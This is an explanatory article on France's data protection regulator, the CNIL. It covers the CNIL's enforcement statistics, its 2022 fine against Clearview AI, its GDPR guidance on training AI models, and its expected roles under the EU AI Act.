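# The CNIL annual report and its record on AI enforcement

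## What the CNIL does and what its annual report counts

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. It answers complaints from the public, inspects companies and public bodies that handle personal data, advises the government on draft laws, publishes guidance, and fines organisations that break the rules. Most AI systems are trained on personal data or process it, so the CNIL was regulating AI well before the EU's AI Act began to add to its tasks in 2025.

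Parliament created the CNIL by the law of 6 January 1978, the loi Informatique et Libertés, partly because of public anger over SAFARI. This government project, which Le Monde revealed in March 1974, would have given every citizen a single number and used it to link different administrations' files. The CNIL takes instructions from no other authority. It has 18 members: six from the high courts, five experts, four members of parliament, two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council and one from the commission on access to administrative documents. They meet once a week and spend much of that time on draft laws and decrees. Marie-Laure Denis has been president since February 2019.

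A law of 6 August 2004 let the CNIL fine organisations (except the State), withdraw authorisations and order organisations to stop processing data, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, strengthened those powers further and is the legal basis for most of the CNIL's work on AI.

The 1978 law also requires the CNIL to report on its work each year. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024), the 44th in the series, came out in April 2024. The edition for 2024 followed in April 2025, and the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) in May 2026. Each February the CNIL publishes a much shorter summary of its sanctions, which the press sometimes calls the annual report. The summary for 2025, the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), is dated 9 February 2026. It gives the enforcement totals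 three months before the full report, but leaves out complaint totals, staff numbers and the budget.

### The path of a case

Most inspections start from a complaint or a tip-off. Anyone can complain. Clerks first check that the CNIL has the power to act and that the file holds enough evidence. For instance, someone who wants a web page taken down must show that they first asked the publisher or the platform. In 2024, the CNIL dealt with 15,639 complaints. It rejected 5,771 at this stage as inadmissible and closed the other 9,868 after looking into them, and it sent several thousand letters that only reminded an organisation of the rules.

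Few complaints lead to an inspection, formal notice or sanction. The CNIL received 16,433 complaints in 2023. By its own count, complaints led to just over 80 inspections, 81 formal notices or reminders, and 22 sanctions that year. The CNIL also opens cases on its own initiative, in response to the news or because the subject is one of its priorities for the year. Its priorities for 2025 were mobile apps, the cybersecurity of local authorities, prison records and the right to erasure, which together accounted for about 30% of inspections.

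An inspection can take four forms, and the CNIL can combine them:

- **On site:** inspectors go to the premises, usually unannounced.
- **Online:** they examine a website or an app, under an assumed identity if need be.
- **On documents:** they send a questionnaire and ask for supporting papers.
- **By hearing:** they summon the organisation's representatives to the CNIL.

The CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025: 165 on site, 126 online, 27 on documents and 5 by hearing. The amount of work involved varies widely. In 2023 the CNIL ran scripts to find websites without a secure connection, and bulk checks of this kind led to about sixty formal notices. An inspection of how a company trained a model would count the same as a quick check of a cookie banner.

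After the inspectors record their findings, the CNIL can close the file, or its president can remind the organisation of its legal obligations or issue a formal notice (*mise en demeure*). A formal notice is an order to comply by a deadline, not a sanction. More serious cases go to a sanction procedure. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, her written answers to the National Assembly before her second term, Denis (2024) described fines as only one of several ways to get organisations to comply. There is some evidence that the milder measures work. According to Victor Nicolle, the CNIL's head of inspections and sanctions, about 90% of the websites that received a formal notice over insecure connections now comply.

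The restricted committee (*formation restreinte*), which has five members and a chair, decides on sanctions. The CNIL's president never chairs it, so the person who issues formal notices does not also impose fines. In the ordinary procedure, a rapporteur presents the case, and the organisation replies and speaks last. The committee can then impose a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also issue a reprimand, or an order with a financial penalty for delay.

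Since 2022 the CNIL has had a simplified procedure for cases that pose no particular difficulty. The chair, or one member whom the chair picks, decides alone, and the fine cannot exceed 20,000 euros. In 2024 this procedure accounted for 69 of the CNIL's 87 sanctions, but only 715,500 euros of the 55.2 million euros in fines.

The CNIL cannot publish the names of organisations it sanctions under its simplified procedure, and it keeps some ordinary decisions confidential too. In 2025, it made ten of its 83 sanctions public. If any of the other 73 involved an AI system, an outsider would probably have no way of knowing.

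In January 2024 Denis said she wanted the CNIL to issue about a hundred simplified sanctions a year and to raise the number of ordinary ones from about twenty to about thirty. It issued 69 simplified and 18 ordinary sanctions in 2024, then 67 and 16 in 2025.

An organisation can challenge a sanction before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The CNIL reports that the court upheld its position in 97.5% of 80 rulings in 2025. This rate is limited evidence about sanctions because few appeals concern them. Of the 89 new appeals that year, most of them to the Conseil d'État, 11 were about sanctions and 53 were from complainants who wanted the CNIL to reopen complaints it had closed.

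### Cases that belong to another country

Some of the largest cases never reach the restricted committee, because the GDPR assigns them to another authority. Under its one-stop shop (*guichet unique*), when an organisation processes data across several EU countries, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead. People in France still complain to the CNIL, which contacts the organisation and, if that doesn't resolve the complaint, passes it to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a decision that binds the lead authority.

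The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority ran the case with the CNIL's help. In July 2024 it fined Uber 290 million euros for sending drivers' data to the United States. The fine was more than five times the total the CNIL itself imposed that year, and the French total doesn't include it.

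This matters for AI because, as Denis pointed out, most of the very large non-European companies have their European headquarters in other EU countries. The CNIL can press its counterparts to open or speed up an investigation, but it cannot decide the case for them. The CNIL sent more than 230 complaints abroad in 2025, according to its *Annual report* (2026), the web page that announced that year's edition. A French complaint about a chatbot would also be sent abroad if the chatbot's maker had its main European office in Dublin.

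Cookies are an exception. The rules on them come from a different EU directive, which France wrote into its own law, and the CNIL can enforce them directly against a foreign company. Its biggest fines are for breaking these rules.

### The yearly totals

| Year | Complaints received | Inspections | Formal notices | Sanctions | Fines (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,077 | 300 to 400 | – | 11 | – |
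| 2022 | 12,193 | 300 to 400 | 147 | 21 | just over 100 |
| 2023 | 16,433 | 340 | 168 | 42 | 89.2 |
| 2024 | 17,772 | 321 | 180 | 87 | 55.2 |
| 2025 | 20,150 | 323 | 143 | 83 | 486.8 |

The figures come from the three editions and from Denis, who gave only a range for inspections since 2018. The amount for 2022 is the CNIL's three-year total of a little over 245 million euros minus the amounts for the other two years.

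Complaints rose by about four fifths between 2018 and 2025, while inspections stayed within the same range. Sanctions doubled in 2024, but all of the increase came from the simplified procedure. The CNIL issued 18 ordinary sanctions in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. So it now punishes many more small breaches than before, and about as many serious ones.

The CNIL's yearly total of fines depends mostly on whether a very large case finished that year, so it is close to useless as a measure of how strict the CNIL has become. On 1 September 2025 the CNIL fined Google 325 million euros over advertisements made to look like emails in Gmail and over cookies at account creation. The same day, it fined Shein 150 million euros for placing trackers on visitors to its shopping site without their consent. These two fines made up 475 of the year's 486.8 million euros, and neither was about AI. Earlier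 totals also came largely from a few decisions. In 2024, for example, a single fine against the telecoms company Orange made up 50 of the 55.2 million euros.

The CNIL counts complaints both gross and net. The net figure leaves out what the CNIL calls series, which are large numbers of complaints about the same incident. For 2024 the gross figure is 17,772 and the net figure is 15,350. Practically all of the difference comes from 2,423 complaints about a data breach at the telecoms operator Free. The CNIL compares the 20,150 complaints of 2025 with the gross figure for 2024, which gives a rise of 13%, whereas a comparison with the net figure gives 31%.

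The CNIL also reports a combined total of "corrective measures", which adds up sanctions, formal notices and the president's reminders. The total for 2024 is 331. Some law-firm notes say 303, but the CNIL's components (87, 180 and 64) add up to 331. The total for 2025 is 259, although the 83 sanctions, 143 formal notices and 31 reminders add up to 257. The CNIL gets to 259 by adding two reprimands that its own breakdown already includes among the 83 sanctions. Either it counted them twice, or the extra two are something else under the wrong label. The discrepancy is small, but there may be only a handful of AI cases in a year, so it is safer to work from the individual decisions than from the totals.

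### Where AI is in these figures

The CNIL sorts complaints by sector and has no separate category for AI. For 2025, the largest groups are telecoms, internet and social networks (29%), work (23%), and commerce and real estate (19%). Health, banking, education, transport and a few other sectors make up the rest. A complaint about software that ranks job applicants would presumably fall under work, and one about a chatbot under internet.

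In the annual report for 2023, a lawyer in the CNIL's complaints department mentions the use of AI in recruitment as one of the problems people bring to her. Her team covers work, health, education and transport, among other areas. The sector chart cannot show how many such complaints there are.

Even the sector shares are hard to compare across years. Telecoms and internet rose from 35% in 2023 to 49% in 2024, then fell to 29% in 2025. The 2023 chart leaves out a series of 1,600 complaints about an email to public employees, and the CNIL has since changed some of the categories.

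The CNIL groups sanctions under a different set of headings, mostly by type of breach. For 2025 it lists cookies (21 organisations), video surveillance of employees (16), poor security, failure to answer the CNIL, failure to respect people's rights, and commercial or political canvassing. Cases under several of these headings could involve an AI system, but the headings would not show it. The annual reports for 2024 and 2025 also cover complaints, inspections and sanctions in one chapter and AI in another, which is largely about guidance, research and support for companies. A reader who wants the enforcement record on AI has to assemble it case by case from scattered paragraphs, published decisions and press releases.

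### Staff and budget

The CNIL had 298 staff and a budget of 28.2 million euros in 2024, and 303 staff and 30.2 million euros in 2025. Its staff has grown by about half since 2018, when it had 200, while complaints have grown by four fifths. Salaries take 26 million euros of the 2025 budget, and fixed costs take most of the remaining 4.2 million, leaving about 500,000 euros for new projects. The department that deals with AI has six people.

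The CNIL received no new posts in the 2026 budget, although the AI Act and several other EU laws give it new work. It has also committed half of its 2026 inspections and enforcement to cybersecurity, which leaves half for all other subjects, including AI.

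## Algorithms, facial recognition and Clearview AI, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 the CNIL treated AI mainly as a question of ethics. The Digital Republic law of 2016 had given it the new task of leading public discussion of the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises, and it chose algorithms and AI as the subject. About 3,000 people took part in 45 debates and events, according to *How can humans keep the upper hand* (2017), the CNIL's summary of the resulting report. Sixty partners, including research centres, trade unions and companies, organised the events. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then the CNIL's president, presented the report on 15 December 2017.

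The CNIL proposed two principles, loyalty and vigilance. Loyalty means that an algorithm must put its users' interests first, including their interests as citizens and members of communities as well as consumers. A social network's feed could please every reader and still fail this test if it split the public into groups that no longer see the same news. Vigilance means that designers, companies and users must keep questioning the systems they work with, through regular procedures. The CNIL considered this necessary because people trust these systems too much and often cannot foresee what they will do.

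Six recommendations followed, for public authorities, companies and citizens:

- educate everyone who designs or uses algorithms;
- make the systems easier to understand, partly by strengthening existing rights;
- improve their design, so that they are not black boxes;
- create a national platform to audit algorithms;
- encourage research on ethical AI and launch a large public-interest project;
- strengthen ethics inside companies, for example with ethics committees.

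None of this gave the CNIL rules to enforce. The loyalty principle even covers algorithms that use no personal data, which are outside data protection law. The GDPR, which began to apply five months later, created narrower rights that the CNIL can enforce, such as a person's right to contest an automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2020 the government set up a body similar to the audit platform, PEReN, whose team of about twenty technical experts helps regulators examine online platforms and their algorithms.

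The CNIL's *Bilan d'activité 2017* lists a formal notice of 28 September 2017 over several breaches in Admission post-bac, the system that allocated university places. The CNIL closed the case in January 2018.

### The editions for 2018 to 2022

The CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2018* has three chapters of analysis, on AI, blockchain and access to police files. The five pages on AI are mostly teaching material. The CNIL explains the difference between systems that follow rules written by programmers and systems that learn from data, and warns readers not to trust the second kind too far. One example is a photo of a panda that a recognition program labels as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. The rest of the chapter is about ethics and diplomacy. At an international conference that the CNIL chaired in 2018, data protection authorities unanimously adopted the CNIL's principles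 of loyalty and vigilance.

The AI chapter mentions no inspections or sanctions. The chapter on police files covers people's right to see their own entries and doesn't discuss software. Elsewhere in the edition, the CNIL records its September 2018 call for a democratic debate on new uses of video cameras, and a 10,000 euro fine for the unlawful use of biometrics in a workplace.

The CNIL's *Bilan d'activité 2019* has a chapter on facial recognition that shares its title with a note the CNIL presented on 15 November 2019. The note was also a contribution to a debate. According to *Reconnaissance faciale* (2019), a summary by the law firm Vigo, it explained the technology, described its technical, ethical and social risks, and set out what organisations should consider before using or testing it.

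The pandemic took up much of the CNIL's time in 2020. The CNIL's *Bilan d'activité 2020* lists 89 authorisations for Covid-19 research among its key figures. The CNIL also received its first complaints about Clearview that year.

Enforcement on these technologies is much more visible in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2021* (2022). Its list of the year's main events has three relevant measures:

- in February, a warning to a sports club over facial recognition to keep banned supporters out of its stadium;
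- in September, a reprimand to the Interior Ministry, which the CNIL cannot fine, over the police's automated fingerprint file;
- in November, the formal notice to Clearview.

The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2022* (2023) has only about a page on AI as such, in the chapter on innovation, alongside mobile apps and cookies. The CNIL describes the AI guides it published online in April 2022 and its decision to create an AI department. It also says it inspects AI systems already in use, but gives no number or example. The Clearview fine is in a different chapter, listed first among the year's main sanctions.

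AI also appears under other headings in that edition. For example, universities and certification bodies had begun to monitor online exams with facial recognition, voice recognition and analysis of how candidates type, and the CNIL held a consultation on the practice. The three inspection priorities for 2022 were commercial canvassing, monitoring of people working from home, and cloud computing, so AI was not a priority in its own right.

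### Augmented cameras and the 2022 to 2024 plan

On 17 February 2022, the CNIL published its strategic plan for 2022 to 2024, which has three themes: people's rights, the GDPR as an asset for organisations, and targeted action on subjects with high stakes for privacy (CNIL, 2022). For the third theme, the CNIL chose augmented cameras, transfers of data to the cloud, and data collection by smartphone apps. Only the cameras directly concern algorithms. The plan did not target language models, which is unsurprising because it came out nine months before ChatGPT.

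The CNIL planned to handle each target as it had handled cookies, by first clarifying the rules, then helping organisations follow them, and only then inspecting and punishing. For cameras, it began with a public consultation on a draft position. The consultation lasted eight weeks and closed on 11 March 2022, according to ActuIA's *The CNIL launches a public consultation on the use of smart cameras*. The final position followed on 19 July.

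An augmented camera is a surveillance camera with software that analyses every image as it comes in. The software can count people, or alert an operator to a fall, an abandoned bag or a crowd forming. It doesn't have to identify anyone, whereas facial recognition matches a face to an identity. But it analyses everyone who passes, while most of what an ordinary camera films gets no attention, because someone has to watch the screen or go back through the recording. A city can often add the software to cameras it already has.

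ActuIA reported that the CNIL already allowed operators to produce anonymous statistics that had no direct operational purpose, such as counts of metro passengers to show travellers which trains were least crowded. For most other uses, the CNIL held that a law or regulation had to come first.

One reason concerns the police and local authorities in particular. The Internal Security Code sets the rules for their street cameras, but *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces* records that the code had no provisions on automatic image analysis. On this view, permission to film a street does not include permission to use software to look for suspicious behaviour there.

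The other reason is the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, which applies to certain uses of personal data. The CNIL (2024) stressed in a later legal annex that people must be able to exercise this right at any time and in practice. Someone walking down a street has no button to click, as they would on a website, and by the time they notice the camera the software has already analysed them. To leave out only the people who had objected, the software would have to recognise them, which would make it even more intrusive. Article 23 of the GDPR allows a national law to restrict rights such as this one if the law includes safeguards. Without such a law, an operator who cannot offer a real way to object cannot lawfully use the camera.

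Some respondents thought that the CNIL was already too willing to accommodate the technology. Renaissance Numérique's *Caméras intelligentes* (2022) urged it, in the title, not to open a new breach in the rule of law. Members of parliament who reported to the Assemblée nationale in April 2023, by contrast, regretted the legal void and wanted lawmakers to fill it, though they described the results of recent trials as mixed. In May 2023, Parliament authorised some uses as an experiment linked to the Paris Olympics. Vie-publique.fr's *Contrôles de la CNIL sur les caméras augmentées* (2023) explained that, after the period of support, the CNIL also made augmented cameras a priority for its 2023 inspections.

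### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company, founded in 2017, that sells a search engine for faces. According to the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning Clearview AI* (2022), Clearview's software copies images of faces, including children's, from freely accessible social networks, company staff pages, blogs and YouTube videos. The company excludes only a few hundred addresses linked to popular adult sites. By the time of the decision, it had collected more than 20 billion images.

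The software computes a biometric template from each photo, a code based on the points of the face. When a customer uploads a picture of someone, the software computes a template for that face, searches the database for similar templates, and displays the matching photos with the address of the page each came from. One of those pages may well be the person's own social media account. Clearview presents the service as a tool for police forces to identify offenders and victims.

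Between May and December 2020, several people complained to the CNIL that they had trouble getting Clearview to show them their data or delete it. The CNIL sent the company a questionnaire in October and received a very partial answer in November. Privacy International, a campaign group, added its own complaint in May 2021. On 26 November 2021, the CNIL's president gave Clearview formal notice to comply within two months. Clearview did not reply to the notice or to reminders in March and April 2022. It sent the restricted committee no written defence and had nobody speak for it at the hearing on 13 October.

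The committee first had to establish that the GDPR applied to Clearview, which had no office in Europe. The regulation covers such a company if its activities are related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The committee reasoned that a Clearview search produces a profile of a person. The profile combines photos, the pages where they appeared and sometimes the place where they were taken, which can reveal habits, interests and opinions. A customer who repeats the search later can see what has changed. The committee considered this enough to count as monitoring, whatever Clearview's purpose was.

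Clearview's lack of a European office also meant that the one-stop shop did not apply. Each national authority could act on its own territory, so the CNIL could decide the French case itself.

The committee found breaches in four areas:

- **Legal basis:** Clearview had not asked for anyone's consent, and the committee rejected legitimate interest as an alternative.
- **Access:** one complainant got an answer only after seven letters and more than four months, and it was incomplete. Clearview also limited people to two requests a year, covering only the previous twelve months of data.
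- **Erasure:** Clearview never answered a complainant who asked it to delete her data.
- **Cooperation:** it answered the questionnaire only in small part and ignored the formal notice.

The committee's reasoning on legitimate interest is also relevant to developers of language models, who collect public web pages on a large scale. The committee held that personal data remains protected when it is publicly accessible, and weighed Clearview's commercial interest against the privacy of the people in the photos. Someone who posts a picture can expect strangers to see it, but not a company to turn it into a biometric template and sell searches to the police. Most of the people in the photos did not know that the software existed. Much of this reasoning depends on the templates and on the purpose of identifying people, so it does not imply that all scraping is unlawful.

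The fine was 20 million euros. Clearview had not disclosed its turnover, but press reports valued the company at 130 million euros in early 2021. The ceiling of 4% of turnover exceeds 20 million euros only for companies with turnover above 500 million, so the committee almost certainly imposed the maximum. The fine was the CNIL's second-largest of 2022, after Microsoft's 60 million euros over cookies, and made up about a fifth of the year's total.

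The committee also ordered Clearview to stop collecting and using the data of people in France without a legal basis, and to delete what it already had. Clearview had two months to comply, after which it faced a penalty of 100,000 euros per day, the legal maximum. DataGuidance reported that in 2023 the CNIL imposed a further 5.2 million euros because Clearview had not complied. That equals 52 days at the full rate. The CNIL counts such a penalty as a separate sanction, so its yearly totals probably include Clearview twice.

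There is no public evidence that Clearview has paid any of the 25.2 million euros. Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine* reports that the company denied that the CNIL had jurisdiction over it. Global Data Review's *Clearview AI's woes continue with new €20 million fine* noted at the time that observers expected it to be hard to make Clearview comply. The Greek and Italian authorities had already fined the company 20 million euros each, but it still had not cooperated with the CNIL.

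A larger fine would probably have made no difference. Clearview had no premises in France for inspectors to visit, so the CNIL had to build much of its case from complaints, the company's privacy policy and information from other European authorities. A company with no European office is also unlikely to have European assets for the State to seize. By contrast, the Dutch authority that fined Uber could enforce its fine.

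Publicity was one of the few ways left to put pressure on Clearview. The committee published its decision partly because most of the people affected had never heard of the company, but ruled that the public version would stop naming it after two years. The CNIL could also act against organisations in France that used the service. In an October 2020 questionnaire, it had asked Clearview about its current and former customers in France and the rest of the EU.

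## The AI action plan, the guidance and the new role under the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, the CNIL created a department for AI. It started with five people, a mix of lawyers and engineers, and has since grown by one. The CNIL (2023) wanted the department to build up the regulator's expertise, prepare for the AI Act, get to know companies and researchers, and help with complaints and corrective measures that involve AI. In August 2022, the Conseil d'État had recommended going further by giving the CNIL more resources and making it the national supervisor of AI systems.

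An action plan followed on 16 May 2023. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) divides the work into four strands:

- understand how AI systems work and how they affect people;
- guide the development of AI that respects personal data;
- support innovative companies and public bodies;
- audit AI systems and protect people.

The plan also set inspection priorities for 2023, which included augmented cameras, the use of AI against benefit fraud, and complaints about ChatGPT.

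Most of the work on the first strand came from LINC, the CNIL's innovation laboratory. It published a dossier on generative AI and articles on watermarks for AI-generated content. In July 2025 it published the first results of its research on how to explain AI decisions. In late 2024 PEReN's technical experts studied deepfakes with LINC and found that non-experts could use online tools to make fakes that people could hardly detect.

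Some of the work that the CNIL reported under its AI action plan predated the plan. The annual report for 2023 lists three webinars that the CNIL put online between November 2022 and March 2023. It also lists, under audit, a self-assessment guide that had been on the CNIL's website since April 2022.

### The how-to sheets

The second strand has produced the most. Many organisations had told the CNIL that they did not know how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to training generative models. In October 2023 the CNIL published seven draft how-to sheets, which drew 43 responses from companies, research institutes, unions, think tanks and individuals. In its annual report for 2024, the CNIL counts 12 sheets, nine of them final, but lists 13 steps that they cover. The report for 2025 has 13 sheets and a checklist.

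The sheets cover the development of an AI system, and their order matters because each answer affects the next. Take a company that wants to train a French chatbot on posts from public home-repair forums, which it would copy automatically (scraping). The first seven steps would go roughly as follows:

1. **Legal regime.** The GDPR covers a commercial chatbot. A system for police investigations would usually come under a separate directive.
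2. **Purpose.** The company must state why it is collecting the data. It cannot list every future use of a general-purpose model, and the CNIL has adapted the principle to such systems. The company could describe the type of model and its main functions.
3. **Roles.** The company decides why and how to use the posts, so it is the controller and carries most of the legal responsibility. A contractor that scrapes on its instructions is a processor, with narrower duties.
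4. **Legal basis.** The company cannot realistically ask every forum user for consent, so it would probably rely on legitimate interest.
5. **Reuse of data.** If the company downloads a dataset that somebody else scraped, it has to check it first, for instance for signs that the collection was illegal. The CNIL accepts reuse in many cases.
6. **Impact assessment.** If the project is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must assess the risks and plan safeguards before it starts.
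7. **Design.** The company should choose a technical approach that needs as little personal data as possible.

The remaining sheets deal with data collection and management, legitimate interest, information for the people concerned, their rights, annotation and security.

The CNIL used the sheets to answer developers who thought the GDPR was too strict for AI. It maintains that the duty to minimise data does not rule out very large datasets, and that developers can keep training data for a long time if they can justify it.

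### Legitimate interest and scraped data

In June 2025 the CNIL published its recommendation on legitimate interest. Relying on legitimate interest has three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary, and it must not disproportionately harm people's rights and interests.

The forum company should pass the first test easily, since it is lawful to build a chatbot and sell it.

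Necessity depends more on the personal data than on the size of the dataset. The chatbot needs a lot of text to learn French and how to fix a tap, but it does not need information about who wrote each post. The company would struggle to justify keeping usernames, email addresses and phone numbers in the training text.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. People who post on a forum expect strangers to read their advice, but many would not expect a company to build a product from it. Still, advice about taps reveals little about its author, and the chatbot, unlike Clearview's search engine, is not meant to identify anyone. The company can strengthen its case by skipping sites that refuse scrapers, publishing a clear notice and letting people opt out before training starts. Legitimate interest would not be enough to justify scraping a forum for people with depression, because the GDPR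 prohibits most uses of health data unless a specific exception applies.

This approach is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's position that most augmented cameras need a specific law because passers-by have no practical way to object. A forum user who never hears about the scraping cannot object either. The best defence of the difference is probably that a developer can wait several weeks between collection and training, and can find a person's posts before it strips out the usernames, whereas a camera's software analyses a passer-by at once. But this only helps people who know about the dataset, so the guidance looks fairly permissive on this point. How well it protects people depends largely on whether the CNIL checks that opt-outs work.

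### When the model itself holds personal data

If the company deleted the forum posts after training, some personal data could remain in the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. During training, the model can memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times. Someone who types the beginning of such a passage may get the rest, including a name or a phone number, even though the model contains no readable copy of the page.

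For this reason, the European Data Protection Board concluded in a December 2024 opinion that the GDPR applies in many cases to models trained on personal data. A model can count as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The CNIL had left models out of its first project on training data in January 2023. It included them in two recommendations in February 2025, one on informing people whose data a model may have memorised and one on their rights.

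These rights are much easier to apply to a dataset than to a model. If a forum user asks for access, the company can search the dataset for their posts. It can also prompt the model to see if it reproduces them, but a few failed prompts prove little, because a different prompt might succeed. If the user objects or asks for erasure, the company can delete the posts so that the next version of the model does not learn from them.

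The existing model is harder to fix. The company could retrain it without the posts, which may be very expensive. It could try machine unlearning, a group of techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. LINC reviewed these techniques in May 2023. Or it could filter the person's details out of the output, although the data would stay in the model. The CNIL describes its recommended solutions as proportionate, so it presumably doesn't expect a developer to retrain a large model after every request.

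Chatbot users can also object to the use of their conversations for training. Each provider has its own procedure, and the CNIL has published instructions for the main ones.

Before anyone can apply these rights to a model, they have to know whether it holds personal data. The PANAME project, which began in June 2025, aims to produce a software library that tests for this. The CNIL's partners are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN. PANAME belongs to the audit strand, as does earlier work with PEReN on methods that need only examples of a model's inputs and outputs, without access to the model or its code. Such methods would be useful against a company that refuses to cooperate. The CNIL's annual report for 2025 explains PANAME's aims but gives no test results.

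Open-source models create another problem because anyone can download one, train it further or combine it with others, and publish the result. If the original developer removes someone's data, the derived models may still contain it. In December 2025 the CNIL released an experimental tool for tracing which models derive from which, and has since updated it. The tool can help someone identify other developers to contact, but each developer would still have to deal with the request.

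### Advice for organisations that use AI

Most organisations buy or download an AI system instead of developing one. The CNIL published a set of answers on generative AI for these organisations in July 2024. Its main advice is to start from a specific need and choose a system that fits it, considering the risks of the use and the limits of the system. A chatbot that helps employees write is less risky than one that helps decide which job applicants to hire. The answers also cover staff training, compliance with the AI Act, and the choice between running a system on the organisation's own machines and using a cloud service. In June 2025 the CNIL added two sets of answers for schools, one for teachers and one for those legally responsible for the data.

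The support strand offers help with individual projects. Its main instrument is the sandbox, a programme in which the CNIL advises a few innovative projects and then publishes the lessons for everyone else. Despite the name, a sandbox project still has to comply with the GDPR. After health in 2021 and education in 2022, the theme for 2023 was AI in public services. The CNIL picked four projects:

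- Albert, a language model for the civil service;
- a tool from France Travail, the public employment service, that helps its advisers suggest services to jobseekers;
- a system in Nantes that gives residents information and advice on their water use;
- a video technology from the Paris transport operator RATP that captures no personal data.

The CNIL also gave some help to four other projects. In its annual report for 2025, it mentions only three supported projects, omitting Albert without explanation. It published the lessons in April 2025, including one on what counts as meaningful human intervention. This is important for a tool like France Travail's, because advisers who simply accept whatever the software suggests aren't really checking it.

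The CNIL also supported Hugging Face, whose platform hosts many of the world's open-source models, through a separate scheme that offers innovative companies six months of help. Julien Chaumond, the company's co-founder and technical director, said in the edition for 2023 that responsible development required developers and the CNIL to work together.

### From the edition for 2023 to the edition for 2025

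The edition for 2023 covers AI in a section of about four pages in the chapter on innovation, although in her foreword Denis called the CNIL "incontournable" (impossible to bypass) in the regulation of AI. In the edition for 2024, AI has its own six-page chapter, on the "indispensable" regulation of AI and algorithms. Besides the guidance, the chapter covers a stunt in La Roche-sur-Yon, where passers-by confided in a new AI voice assistant that was really a CNIL employee hidden nearby. The chapter in the edition for 2025 is the same length but is now titled "Regulating AI and supporting innovation".

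The new title is weak evidence of a softer line, because the section's heading in the 2023 edition already included "innovative" AI and support for companies was part of the plan from the start. AI's rise among the CNIL's priorities is a clearer change. The strategic plan for 2025 to 2028 puts AI first, ahead of the protection of minors, cybersecurity, and everyday uses such as mobile apps and digital identity. The CNIL's four aims for AI closely resemble the 2023 strands. They are more expertise, clearer rules, public awareness, and methods and tools for checking AI systems. The last aim suggests that the CNIL did not yet have a full set of audit tools at the start of 2025.

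Politicians have also pressed the CNIL on innovation. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025) covers a hearing with Denis on 17 December 2025. Guillaume Kasbarian, a member of parliament, asked how France could regulate AI and still let the industry grow at least as fast as in neighbouring countries. Denis had already rejected the idea that regulation caused Europe's lag in AI. She pointed out that most of the AI Act did not apply yet, and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 50% in the United States. This is a good argument about the AI Act but a weaker one about the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

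### Four roles under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Each country has to choose the authorities that will enforce these rules. In the edition for 2025, Denis lists four roles that the government has given the CNIL, "subject to confirmation by Parliament":

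- **Data protection:** the CNIL continues to apply the GDPR to AI systems that use personal data.
- **Prohibited uses:** it checks that nobody uses the banned systems.
- **Fundamental rights:** it can raise the alarm about high-risk systems that threaten people's rights.
- **Market surveillance:** it supervises many of the high-risk systems.

The caveat applies mainly to the second and fourth roles, for which Parliament's decision matters. The CNIL already has the first role under the GDPR and says it officially received the third in 2025.

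Market surveillance would be a new kind of work. Under the GDPR, the CNIL examines what an organisation does with people's data. A market surveillance authority checks whether a product meets legal requirements, much as other authorities do for toys or medical devices. The CNIL expects to certify some systems itself. In a draft of 9 September 2025, DGCCRF and DGE (2025), the government departments for consumer protection and for business, divided the high-risk areas as follows:

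| High-risk area | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL |
| Employment | CNIL |
| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Border control | CNIL |
| Education and training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training |
| Essential services | CNIL, and the banking supervisor ACPR for financial institutions |
| Justice | The highest courts for systems that courts use, CNIL for the rest |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and the media regulator Arcom |
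| Critical infrastructure | Security officials in two ministries |

The full scheme has 17 authorities. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the CNIL would oversee 15 types of use, more than any other authority. ANSSI and PEReN would share their technical experts with all the authorities.

### Where the new role stands in December 2026

France missed the EU's 2 August 2025 deadline for designating its AI Act authorities. The government planned to include them in a bill in November 2025, but the version it submitted to Parliament left them out. The scheme was before Parliament again by May 2026, when the CNIL's annual report for 2025 came out. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) prematurely described the CNIL as already the designated authority, although the CNIL itself wrote that Parliament was still examining the scheme. It is unclear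 whether Parliament has passed it since.

The EU has also moved to delay the rules for high-risk systems, many of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as a report by the French Sénat explains. The European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, still had to adopt the text formally. The European Commission originally proposed December 2027 as the latest start date for the areas in the table, which would give the CNIL about another year to prepare.

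The bans are more urgent because they have applied since February 2025. The CNIL can use the GDPR against a banned system that processes personal data, but it needs Parliament's confirmation to enforce the bans under the AI Act.

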